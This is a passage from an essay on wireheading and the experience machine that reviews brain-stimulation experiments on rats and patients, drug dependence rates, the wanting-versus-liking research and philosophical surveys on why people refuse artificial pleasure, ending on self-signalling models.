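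However, rats do not always want more. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a structure deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst, pressed over 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But another rat, whose electrode was further forward, pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day and only 1,000 times when it had the whole day. Olds thought such animals had probably had enough.

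Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats control over the strength of the current. Each rat had two levers that delivered the same burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Over sessions of four and six hours, both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within narrow limits. A stronger current reaches more cells, and Olds had found places where it spread into neighbouring tissue that the animals disliked having stimulated. Increasing the current therefore does not necessarily produce more reward, although the wireheading puzzle assumes that reward can increase without limit.

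### What else the rat could have had

The best-known claim about these animals is that they will starve to get the stimulation. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces Olds's account of a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours. The rat stopped where it received stimulation and never went on to the food.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied the choice between food and brain stimulation more carefully. Their rats could press a lever for food only during a limited time each day, and during that time a second lever offered stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the time pressing for stimulation and ate too little to survive. They could not take the stimulation first and eat later, because food was no longer available.

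Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, asked whether brain stimulation is more rewarding than other rewards or merely reduces the appetite for them. They tested 16 rats deprived of water for 23½ hours. In daily half-hour sessions, the rats could press one lever for water and, on four of the days, another lever on the opposite wall for stimulation. Eight rats neglected the water, pressing for it less than half as often as before on all four days, with no sign of recovery. After two weeks' rest, the experimenters repeated the test with food, and the same eight rats neglected it.

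Rossi and Stutz had recorded on tape exactly when each rat stimulated itself. They then switched off the lever and played the tapes back, so that each rat received the current at the same moments without pressing for it. The rats ate and drank as much as they otherwise did. The current had therefore left their hunger and thirst intact, and the rats had preferred it to food and water when they had to choose.

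Half the rats kept eating and drinking, probably because of where their electrodes were placed. Of the eight that neglected food and water, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres that runs through the reward system, and the eighth had one in an area where many of those fibres meet. None of the eight that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz conceded that they could not separate the strength of the reward from its location. Still, the results are good evidence for premise 3 in the case of a rat with a well-placed electrode and only half an hour a day to eat, drink and stimulate itself.

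Whether stimulated rats starve themselves depends a great deal on the setting. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) stimulated the same bundle in 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food and water always in the cage. The rats explored more at first, ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4 to 6 per cent of their weight, but regained it with the current still on. Furlanetti and colleagues also point out that researchers later produced the same self-starvation without stimulating the brain. For example, rats that have a running wheel and can eat only at fixed times may run until they starve, yet few people would conclude from this that running is the best thing in a rat's life.

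These 12 rats had no lever, which probably explains much of the difference. A constant current follows everything the rat does, including eating, so it reinforces no action more than any other. The same may be true of Muehlhauser's imaginary machine, which most people refuse, because it supplies pleasure continuously and has no button. The frantic lever pressing in the early experiments is poor evidence of what life on such a machine would be like.

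In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let a single rat press a lever to stimulate its brain at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one must have stopped to drink, and it must have eaten and slept at least a little. Its average of about 1,750 presses an hour leaves room for that, since Olds often recorded 5,000 an hour from rats with electrodes in the back of the hypothalamus. One rat is a very small sample, but it suggests that an animal with constant access can spend much of its time stimulating its brain without dying of it.

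Drugs injected into a vein also reach the reward system without passing through the senses. With unlimited access to stimulants, rats and monkeys have taken them to the point of severe weight loss and death, but in most of these experiments the animals had very little else to do. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues in France let rats choose either intravenous cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin on each trial, and 94 per cent of the rats preferred the sweet water. The result was the same with sugar. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference. Rats that had already been increasing their cocaine intake, which researchers regard as a sign of addiction, also preferred the sweet water.

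Timing may partly explain this result. A sweet taste is immediate, while cocaine takes some seconds to reach the brain, and electrode experiments show that a delay of even one second between the press and the current can reduce pressing. The result still rules out the view that anything acting directly on the reward system will be preferred to anything taken by mouth.

In work published in 2015 and 2018, Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in Geneva made the dopamine neurons of mice sensitive to light, so that pressing a lever switched on a laser and immediately activated those neurons. This is closer to pure wireheading than using an old-fashioned electrode, which excites every kind of cell around its tip. The mice learned to press eagerly, but when the experimenters added electric shocks to the feet, only about 60 per cent carried on pressing and the rest largely gave up.

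### Patients with electrodes

The first evidence about people comes from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans who implanted electrodes in patients from the 1950s to the 1970s. His work was unethical. Many of his patients had severe mental illnesses, and it is doubtful that they could freely consent to experimental brain surgery. He also had no proper comparison group and relied on what patients told the doctor treating them. In one case, published in 1972, he used stimulation to try to make a young gay man, known as patient B-19, attracted to women.

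B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and when the staff took the device away he protested and pleaded to use it a few more times. Heath and his co-author described him as almost overwhelmed with euphoria, but they expected to find pleasure, and B-19's own reported remarks are milder.

An earlier patient of Heath's, a man with epilepsy, could choose among buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. He described stimulation of the septal area as pleasant, but the button he pressed most often stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and made him irritable. He explained that it brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing in the hope of getting it. An observer who only counted presses would have wrongly concluded that he enjoyed this button most.

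In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could control the current at home. The current also produced erotic sensations. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

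Her case resembles the rats more closely than any other human case. It shows that compulsive self-stimulation can happen to a person who has a home, a family and other things to do, but not how often it happens. Portenoy and colleagues published the case because it was unusual, and they would not have written a paper about a patient who used her stimulator sensibly for years.

A third patient behaved differently. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik and colleagues reported on a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main places where the brain releases dopamine. While his doctors were testing settings, he became happier as they raised the current, until he felt overwhelmed by happiness. He thought this feeling was unrealistically good and preferred a lower setting. Before he went home, however, he asked for a little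 more current so that he would be somewhat happier over the following weeks, and the doctors declined.

This man had felt what people only imagine in the thought experiments, so he did not answer out of ignorance of how the stimulation feels. He wanted to be happier than he was, but not as happy as the stimulation could make him. Most people probably have a weak desire for reward mixed with many other desires, which would lead to a request like his. But his doctors controlled the stimulation, and he had only a short time at the highest setting. If he had controlled it himself for a month, he might have ended up like Portenoy's patient.

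Doctors have also stimulated the medial forebrain bundle in people with severe depression that other treatments had not helped. Furlanetti and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which many patients' symptoms improved quickly. Rats neglect their food to stimulate this same bundle, but the patients, like the 12 rats, receive the current regardless of what they do.

### How many drug users become dependent

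One reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* dismissed what people say they would do, and predicted that if a cheap experience machine existed "our streets would be deserted". Drug use gives a rough idea of how likely people with other things in their lives are to get hooked once they try it.

In 1994 James Anthony and colleagues used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many people who had tried a drug had ever become dependent on it. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a later, larger American survey to estimate a user's lifetime chance of becoming dependent.

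| Drug | Users who had become dependent (1994 estimate) | Lifetime chance of dependence (2011 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The 2011 figures are mostly higher, partly because they include dependence that had not yet begun at the time of the interviews. On either estimate, about four in five people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. The toy learner, which never stops after its first few presses, is therefore a bad model of most drug users. Unlike the learner, most users have friends, jobs and some idea of what the drug will do to them.

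The numbers probably underestimate how strongly an ideal wire would attract people, because it would have none of the drawbacks that give drug users reasons to stop. People who try heroin are also not a random sample of the population, though it is hard to tell which way this biases the comparison.

Tobacco is at the top of both columns, but hardly anyone would call smoking the most intense pleasure available. If the drugs that most often caused dependence were simply the ones that felt best, heroin and cocaine should rank well above tobacco.

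### Whether wireheads are happy

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Are wireheads happy?*, argues that when people and animals go to great lengths to get the current back, this may show only that they want it, not that they enjoy it. He compares this to eating Pringles. On most days he feels no desire for them, but after eating one he badly wants a second, although his opinion of how they taste has not changed. Similarly, rats that have given up on a disconnected lever will often start pressing it again after a single free pulse of current.

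He also describes the reverse, in which he enjoyed every moment of trying to write a novel but could not make himself sit down to it and never got past the second chapter.

The evidence that wanting and liking can separate comes mostly from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his collaborators. They measured liking by the lip-licking mentioned earlier. Human babies also lick their lips at sugar, and hungry rats lick more at sweet tastes, just as hungry people report enjoying food more. These parallels are the main reason for treating the reactions as signs of pleasure, although they cannot prove what a rat feels.

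In 1989 Berridge and colleagues tested rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant pathways. The rats no longer fed themselves and would have starved with food in front of them. But when the experimenters put sugar into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They seemed to have stopped wanting food while still liking it.

Two years later Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, who had run the 20-day experiment, used the same method to test electrical stimulation. They chose rats that started to eat whenever a current reached the side of the hypothalamus, a region that rats will also press a lever to stimulate. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more at sugar while it was on. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike. The current apparently made the rats want to eat food without making them enjoy it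 more.

Drug studies in people also suggest that wanting and liking are separate. Muehlhauser cites experiments in which volunteers took drugs that raised their dopamine levels. The size of the rise correlated with how much they wanted more of the drug, but not with how much they liked it. In other studies, drugs that block dopamine reduced people's desire for amphetamine and cocaine but not their pleasure in taking them.

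Alexander concludes that someone who found a black-market brain surgeon might not end up happy, and would "just really really want to keep the wirehead circuit running". This is a fair warning about what could happen, but it can't be true of every wirehead. B-19 reported pleasure, Portenoy's patient reported erotic sensations and Synofzik's patient reported more happiness than he could use. It is doubtful, though, whether they liked the stimulation nearly enough to explain 1,500 presses in three hours or a sore on the finger. Heath's patient with the elusive memory shows that people don't always press most for what they enjoy most, since he pressed most for what he enjoyed less.

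This affects an argument economists often make, that people's actions reveal what they prefer, whatever they say. Alexander recalls a writer who joked about a poll in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. Since all of them were free to leave and none had, the writer concluded that two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters. Alexander replies that a man who works late to buy a phone may enjoy his family more than the phone, yet be more motivated to work. By the same reasoning, a wirehead's pressing does not prove that the wire gives him what he was looking for in life.

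People also might not choose enjoyment if they had to choose between it and getting what they want. One of Alexander's readers had studied the research on happiness, which recommended peaceful hobbies and fewer stressful goals. This reader expected to like such a life but found the prospect unappealing and preferred to get what they wanted. Another reader had followed the same research, taking long walks and caring little about money or a career, and reported being much happier but constantly struggling not to want other things.

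Premise 3, that wireheading gives more reward than anything else a person could choose, is therefore true only on some readings. If reward means whatever strengthens the behaviour before it, some electrodes outdo food and water for a rat with half an hour to choose, and one outdid family life for Portenoy's patient. Even on this reading, the cocaine experiments and the mice that stopped when the shocks began show that direct action on the reward system does not always outweigh everything else. If reward means enjoyment, nobody has shown that any wire provides more of it than an ordinary good life. A person who refuses the kind of wire surgeons can fit today may simply not want to crave something they hardly enjoy, which is not puzzling.

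Refusing the wire is puzzling again if it produces liking as well as wanting, but such a wire seems harder to build. Berridge's group has found spots in the rat brain, about a cubic millimetre in size, where injecting an opioid drug makes rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar. According to one of Alexander's sources, any of several routes in the brain can produce desire, but increasing pleasure requires activating different opioid sites together. An electrode that excites whatever lies near its tip is therefore more likely to produce desire than pleasure. Nobody has yet built a wire that reliably produces intense and lasting enjoyment, so the only evidence about whether people would accept one is how they answer when someone describes it to them.

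## What people choose when asked about an experience machine

Premise 4 of the puzzle is that people who understand the offer of a wire refuse it. muflax doubted this because anyone could reverse the thought experiments behind it, and by 2011 philosophers had begun reversing them and surveying people's answers. Nearly all of their surveys ask about Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a whole life, rather than about a wire, so they test the premise only indirectly.

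### Nozick's offer

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to suppose that neuropsychologists could make them think and feel that they were making a friend or reading an interesting book. Users choose their experiences with the help of businesses that have researched many other people's lives. They stay connected for life, except for a short break every two years to choose their next experiences. Nozick assumed, without surveying anyone, that most people would refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

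The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces a 1989 version in which Nozick closed several loopholes. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines. Everyone can have one, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Users forget that they connected, so knowing that their experiences are artificial cannot spoil them, and a random device can add uncertainty for anyone who wants it. The choice is for the rest of one's life, with no trial period.

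In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reported putting the 1974 story to 79 first-year students. He handed out survey sheets in marketing and philosophy lectures, each with one of seven scenarios. The answers were anonymous and had no effect on grades. Sixty-six of the 79 students (about 84 per cent) preferred to live in reality, and the philosophy students did not differ significantly from the marketing students. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version of the story in a study published in 2018, and 71 per cent of their participants refused.

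Nozick was therefore right about how most people answer his question, but they might give that answer without caring about reality. They might prefer the life they already have (status quo bias), or they might be refusing a different machine from the one he described, such as one that could break down.

### People who imagine they are already connected

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing for status quo bias by asking people to imagine that they are already in an experience machine and could leave. People who refuse to enter because real life matters to them should want to get out, while those who merely dislike change should stay.

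Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, whether they would leave an experience machine, and published the results in 2010. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes part of his wording. The students read that a machine had produced their whole lives so far, and that even the unpleasant parts, such as queuing for concert tickets, had led up to greater pleasure. They were told that they had been connected by mistake, in place of someone else. They could stay connected and have the staff remove their memory of being told this, or they could go back to their real lives.

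De Brigard told one group nothing about their lives outside the machine, and 54 per cent chose to leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 13 per cent chose to leave. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still chose to stay. When he later told other students that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

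The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13 per cent with the 84 per cent who chose reality in Nozick's story, and attributes the drop to status quo bias. This exaggerates the effect, because the 13 per cent comes from the prison story, where wanting to avoid prison is reason enough not to choose reality. A fairer comparison is with the 54 per cent who chose reality when told nothing about their real lives. That is still a drop of 30 percentage points, but the 54 per cent comes from a group of only 24 people, so chance alone could move it by about 20 points either way.

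In the reversed story the machine is the status quo, so a dislike of change now favours staying in it, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. If this bias is equally strong in both directions, the unbiased answer lies halfway between the two results. In Nozick's story 16 per cent chose the machine and in De Brigard's 46 per cent did, so the unbiased figure would be 31 per cent, with about 69 per cent choosing reality. This estimate is rough because the two groups of students came from different countries and De Brigard's story did not say how pleasant life outside would be.

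People who leave the machine also lose their relationships, not just a familiar life. In De Brigard's experiment, everyone a student remembers loving is inside the machine. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, wrote a similar story in which the staff promise a client that friends, loved ones and projects will all be there if the client stays. In 2011 Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's experiment for this imbalance, its small groups and its reliance on students. Smith questioned a more varied set of people in two countries, and when leaving meant starting life anew, 71 per cent stayed. His experiments suggested that the loss of relationships could make status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is. A man who won't leave his wife, even after learning that a machine produced her, is staying because of her and not merely because he prefers things as they are.

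*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still gives status quo bias as an explanation, along with risk aversion. Risk aversion could affect the answers to both stories, since the students in each compare a life they know with one they have only heard about.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers had already argued, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. To reduce the bias without just reversing it, he wrote a story about a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will not remember choosing.

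The story is also designed to prevent misunderstandings. Readers imagine that they have used such a machine themselves and found it an unpredictable mixture of remarkable experiences, in which they still seemed to make their own decisions and sometimes felt grief. They are to assume that the machine always works perfectly and to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society. They then say what would be best for Boris himself.

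About 55 per cent of the students chose the machine for him. Weijers also tested two intermediate versions. He divided the change from Nozick's story into steps of 16, 12 and 12 percentage points in his workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). The middle rows of this table are approximate because they are calculated from those steps.

| Version of the story | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
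|---|---|---|
| Nozick's, for oneself | 16% | 84% |
| With fewer distractions, for oneself | about 32% | about 68% |
| With fewer distractions, for a stranger | about 44% | about 56% |
| For a stranger who has lived half his life in each | 55% | 45% |

Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo. Weijers had found a gap of the same size in 2011. When students were told that Boris had lived both in the machine and in reality, 75 of 124 chose the machine for him, compared with 45 of 93 when he had not. Status quo bias is therefore probably real, but it changes the answers of about one person in eight, far fewer than De Brigard's results suggested.

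People's choices are harder to interpret when they choose for a stranger instead of themselves. Weijers thought that people decide more rationally when they are less involved. But they may also apply different standards to strangers. A woman might advise a stranger to take a secure office job, but turn down the same job herself because she wants to paint. We learn little from her advice about whether her wish to paint is a bias.

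*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) describes how hedonists use results of this kind to deny that people widely prefer reality to the machine. They are right that the large majority for reality in Nozick's version depends on how he told the story. However, 45 per cent of Weijers's students chose reality for Boris even though most of his real experiences had been much less enjoyable. Weijers concluded only that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that well-being depends on mental states alone.

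### When both lives are equally happy

Someone can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist, because they may think that contact with reality is good for him but that the extra pleasure is worth more. Rowland argues that many people hold this view, and that De Brigard's results support it, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for a prison. Someone who cares about both pleasure and reality will give up reality if keeping it means losing enough pleasure.

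To see whether people care about reality at all, Rowland described a case in which Boris will be just as happy in the machine as in real life. Half of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine and half in reality. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 73 said he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

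The survey did not let people answer that it makes no difference. This is less damaging than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims when it calls the omission a mistake that severely undermines the result. People who think the two lives are equally good should split about evenly when forced to choose, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most of the explanations treated reality as important in itself.

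Offering equally happy lives creates a more serious difficulty, which Buscicchi (2021) calls the freebie problem in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. If Boris will be equally happy either way, he loses no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case something else matters too. The 90 per cent who chose reality may include many who would give it up for a slightly happier life. A wire is supposed to offer much more pleasure than ordinary life, so Rowland's survey can show that people prefer reality, but not that they prefer it strongly enough to refuse a wire.

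### Refusals that ignore the terms

Weijers also asked the students who read Nozick's story to explain their choice. By his count, 34 per cent of those who refused did not accept some part of the story, for example because they worried that the machine would malfunction or fail to deliver the promised experiences. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. He attributed another 10 per cent of refusals to overactive imagination, meaning that the students had added frightening details of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some of these students only wrote that the machine seemed scary or unnatural. Unnaturalness is one of the objections Nozick expected, so it is unfair to count it as an error.

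If no student made both mistakes, these answers account for about 29 of the 66 refusals. Removing them leaves 37 students who refused and 13 who accepted, so 74 per cent still chose reality. About 9 per cent of the refusers complained that coming out every two years would be depressing, and leaving them out as well lowers the figure to about 70 per cent. The students who read the story with fewer distractions chose reality at nearly the same rate, about 68 per cent. Both methods suggest that misunderstandings explain some of the refusals of Nozick's machine, but not most of them.

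Both calculations assume that the students gave their real reasons. Weijers acknowledges that they may not have, since a person can reach a judgement unconsciously and make up a justification afterwards.

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophers follow the terms of the story more carefully than laypeople. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were inconsistent, and they did only slightly better than people without the training. Imaginative failures affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople. Some of the philosophers explained that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad, although the terms of the story required them to set such things aside.

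Published philosophy contains similar mistakes. The machine in Nozick's story supplies the pleasures of love and friendship by definition, whatever real technology can do. In 2016 Ben Bramble nevertheless argued that it could not provide them, because artificial intelligence was too primitive to imitate people's speech, expressions and gestures.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 77 per cent of professional philosophers said they would not enter the machine, or leaned that way, and about 13 per cent said they would, or leaned that way. Given Löhr's results, this majority is not much better evidence than a majority of students would be. For decades textbooks presented the machine as a decisive objection to hedonism, so some philosophers may be repeating what they learned as undergraduates.

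Smith argued more generally that no survey can work here, because someone filling in a form is not in the state of mind of a person facing the machine. The Encyclopedia replies that a calm judgement is a better guide to what is valuable than a choice made under strong emotion. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to assess hedonism, but it doesn't help establish whether people would really turn down a wire, because a real offer would come with whatever fear, curiosity or temptation the survey leaves out.

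### Family and friends

Smith's criticism led Weijers to test how much relationships matter. He asked 140 American adults on Mechanical Turk to imagine being offered, in 2062, a permanent place in an experience machine, having tried one before. Life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness and disability, but each machine serves one person, so everyone they met inside would be a simulation. 58 per cent said that refusing would be best for themselves.

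Another 101 people read the same story, but were also told that all their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places in machines of their own and could no longer be contacted, either in reality or in a machine. Only 32 per cent of this group said they should refuse.

Both groups were told to ignore the effects on their family and friends, so a sense of duty should not have made any difference, though perhaps people could not ignore it. The addition also makes reality much worse for the person choosing, who will never see anyone they love again if they stay, so even a strict hedonist should find the machine more attractive. The change of 26 percentage points shows that other people are a large part of what makes reality worth choosing, but not whether people value their friends for their own sake or for the pleasure of their company.

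Nearly a third of the second group would turn down a happier and healthier life to stay in a world without anyone they now care about. Family ties cannot explain those refusals, and the instructions ruled out malfunction.

In 2011, one reader of *why no wireheading* objected to a similar simulator only because it removed memories and did not allow contact with real people. This reader would have entered with negligible misgivings if the machines kept memories intact and were networked so that real people could meet inside them. Someone can object to particular features of a machine like these without being attached to the physical world.

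Weijers also looked for differences between people who accepted and people who refused. In the first group of participants, those who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept. Other things being equal, one extra point of interest in virtual reality on a seven-point scale would lower a 58 per cent chance of refusing to about 47 per cent. People who reported that their lives were going well refused more often. Weijers warned that some of these patterns may be due to chance, because he tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

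The link with virtual reality fits muflax's comment in the 2011 discussion. Intense meditation, some drug use and vivid dreams had made wireheading seem fairly familiar to muflax, who had assumed that anyone thinking seriously about it would have had similar experiences. If familiarity makes such offers more attractive, the refusal rates that philosophers have recorded could fall as the technology becomes common. The clear majority for reality among students in 2012 would then reflect the period as much as human nature.

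### Pills and pure pleasure

The machine in all these stories gives people a false picture of the world, which a wire does not. Hindriks and Douven tested something closer to a wire, an "experience pill" that provides the pleasure without altering what people perceive. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. They also offered a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which 89 per cent accepted.

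The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we should not compare the experience pill with the machine, because someone who takes the pill stays in touch with reality and gives up only the fit between their feelings and their situation. This makes the pill less useful for answering Nozick's question but more useful for understanding wireheading. Responses to the pill suggest that about half of people have no decisive objection to artificial pleasure as such. The other half would refuse the pill even though they would keep their friends and still see the world as it is.

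The pill is still much milder than what muflax meant in *why no wireheading*, which was direct stimulation of all the reward circuitry. muflax called the result "collapsing into orgasmium". Someone on the pill could still have dinner with friends, in an unusually good mood, but a person in that state would not be doing anything. The reader who was willing to enter a networked simulator found pure orgasmium more repellent.

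Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, asked people about a future in which everyone is connected to a machine that produces pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future to bring about, and she concluded that most people are not hedonists.

This is the most direct survey evidence on pure bliss, and it counts against muflax's doubt that most people object to wireheading. But asking whether all of humanity should end up this way is different from offering one person a wire. Someone might accept a wire and still be appalled by a world in which nobody writes songs or raises children. Others might refuse a wire but accept such a world. The participant in 2011 who objected that a wirehead uses up resources was not sure whether they objected to wireheading everyone sustainably for ever.

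We also can't infer from the 5.3 per cent how people would answer if they imagined themselves already connected. Researchers could easily adapt De Brigard's reversal to test this. They could tell people that they have lived in pure bliss for years and have just woken for a moment, then ask whether they want to go back. Loyalty to friends or projects inside the machine could be a reason to return in De Brigard's original story, but not in this one, because a life of pure bliss would include neither.

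## Refusal as a signal to others and to oneself

People who answer a survey about wireheading don't have to live with their choice, but it still reflects on them. A student who chooses reality seems to care about truth and friendship, while one who chooses pleasure may look lazy or sad. If people refuse wireheading because of how refusing makes them look, their answers are weak evidence of what they want.

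### Three versions of the explanation

A man at a dinner party may think wireheading sounds wonderful but call it horrible because his new girlfriend is listening. He knows what he wants and why he is hiding it, so he would probably tell the truth on an anonymous form.

In unconscious signalling, the man believes what he says. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and in 2011 he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the case in detail. Other people may notice the strain on a liar who has to remember the truth while telling a different story. Someone who believes his own falsehood doesn't show this strain, and people are more likely to forgive him if they find out. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson similarly argue that in everyday life people hide selfish motives, such as a wish for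 status, from themselves so that they can act on them while honestly professing better ones. Wei Dai goes further and models the unconscious as a separate agent that seeks status. If the dinner guest is signalling unconsciously, he does feel horror at the wire, but he feels it because it makes a good impression.

People can also signal to themselves, even when they have no audience. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) builds on a model that Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec introduced in 1995. In this model, people cannot observe their own characters directly, so they learn about them partly from what they do. A woman who goes running in the rain when nobody is watching gets some pleasing evidence that she is disciplined. She might refuse a wire because accepting it would give her unwelcome evidence about her character.

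### What a refusal would tell other people

Refusing bliss may impress other people because they have nothing to offer a wirehead. A wirehead's happiness alone would not obviously put them off, since most people like cheerful company.

*Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) describes a model by Lie-Panis and André in which people play many trust games over their lives. Cheating brings a larger immediate gain, but people sometimes see what a player does and tell others, which affects who will deal with that player later. The players who cooperate are those who care enough about the future benefits of a good reputation to give up the immediate gain.

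Suppose a man could gain 10 by cheating his business partner, and his reputation brings him 3 a year in help and company. Over 20 years his reputation is worth 60, so he does better to stay honest unless he cares very little about the future. If he got all his enjoyment from a wire, his reputation would be worth nothing to him, and the threat of losing it would not restrain him. He might not cheat, since he would have no use for the money, but he would not make the effort to help his partner either.

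Someone who says they would choose wireheading tomorrow is telling their spouse and colleagues that they would easily give up those relationships. A refusal suggests that the speaker still needs other people and will go on treating them well. This gives people a reason to refuse in public whether or not they mean it.

### Why people condemn harmless pleasure

Fitouchi and his co-authors try to explain why many societies condemn gluttony, drinking, masturbation and idleness even when nobody gets hurt. They propose that people believe it takes self-control to keep promises, share and stay faithful, and that overindulgence weakens self-control. Anyone who believes both will expect a glutton to become a cheat. People can draw this conclusion even if the beliefs are false, and the evidence that people can train their self-control is mixed.

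In two studies, more than 1,100 participants considered a person who had started to indulge more in pleasures such as food and masturbation. They expected this person to become more likely to refuse to help a friend, leave work to colleagues and cheat on a partner. In the statistical analysis, participants' expectation that the person would lose self-control accounted for all of this effect. Ethnographers in North India recorded a similar belief about the *chatora*, a person addicted to sweets. Their informants thought that anyone who could not resist sweets would give in to other temptations too, and might end up stealing.

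A rival theory attributes such condemnation to disgust at impurity. Fitouchi and his co-authors cite a British survey about people addicted to heroin, in which fear of violence explained 23.5 per cent of the variation in hostile attitudes and the perceived risk of contagion explained 0.9 per cent.

*Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control* (Fitouchi and Nettle, 2025) tested the theory in five further experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one, participants imagined a trial in which researchers made one group consume more bodily pleasures than a similar control group. Participants expected the indulgent group to lose self-control and cheat more. Because the two groups started out alike, participants must have thought that pleasure corrupts people, not merely that untrustworthy people are drawn to it. In another experiment, participants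 expected a village that relaxed its rules on sex, food and alcohol to become less cooperative. However, they disliked the idea of enforcing strict prohibitions even more than the idea of relaxing the rules.

The 2022 article drew 28 published commentaries. One objected that several examples run against the theory's predictions and doubted that self-control and cooperation are related in general. Another criticised the article's picture of pleasure as one-sided. *The puritanical moral contract* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2023) responded to these and other criticisms. A meta-analysis of economic games gives some support to the doubt about self-control, since it found no association between players' self-control and how much they cooperated. The original article cites contrary evidence from a study of Brazilian fishermen who shared a lake. The more impulsive men cooperated as much as the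 others in a game but were more likely to overfish the lake. A study of one lake is weak evidence against a meta-analysis, but the theory only requires people to believe that self-control matters for cooperation.

The theory does not explain very well why people refuse wireheading. People condemn indulgence because they expect it to lead to adultery, theft or violence, and a wirehead who lies still all day is unlikely to commit any of these. They may condemn wireheading anyway because it resembles heroin use. But condemnation of pleasure is weakest in the richest countries, where philosophers have run most of their experience machine surveys, and most people there still refuse Nozick's offer. So a low opinion of pleasure is probably not the main reason for refusal.

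### How self-signalling works

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec begin with a doctoral student who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend, who knew that she had nothing to show for about six years' work, laughed that she would never finish it. She threw her drink at him. She may have talked herself into believing what she said, or she may have known better and felt compelled to say it anyway. Their model allows for both possibilities. A person gives each option x the value

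V(x) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here θ is a trait that the person cares about but cannot observe directly, such as how devoted they are to things other than pleasure. TheSatisfaction term u(x, θ) is how satisfying x would be if they got it without choosing it. The term v(θ) is how pleased they would be to learn that their trait is θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability they give to θ after seeing themselves choose x. The weight λ is how much such news matters to them.

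Suppose a woman values wireheading at 10 and her present life at 6. On those figures alone, she would accept. But she also values what refusing signals about her at 5, so refusing is worth 11 in total and she refuses.

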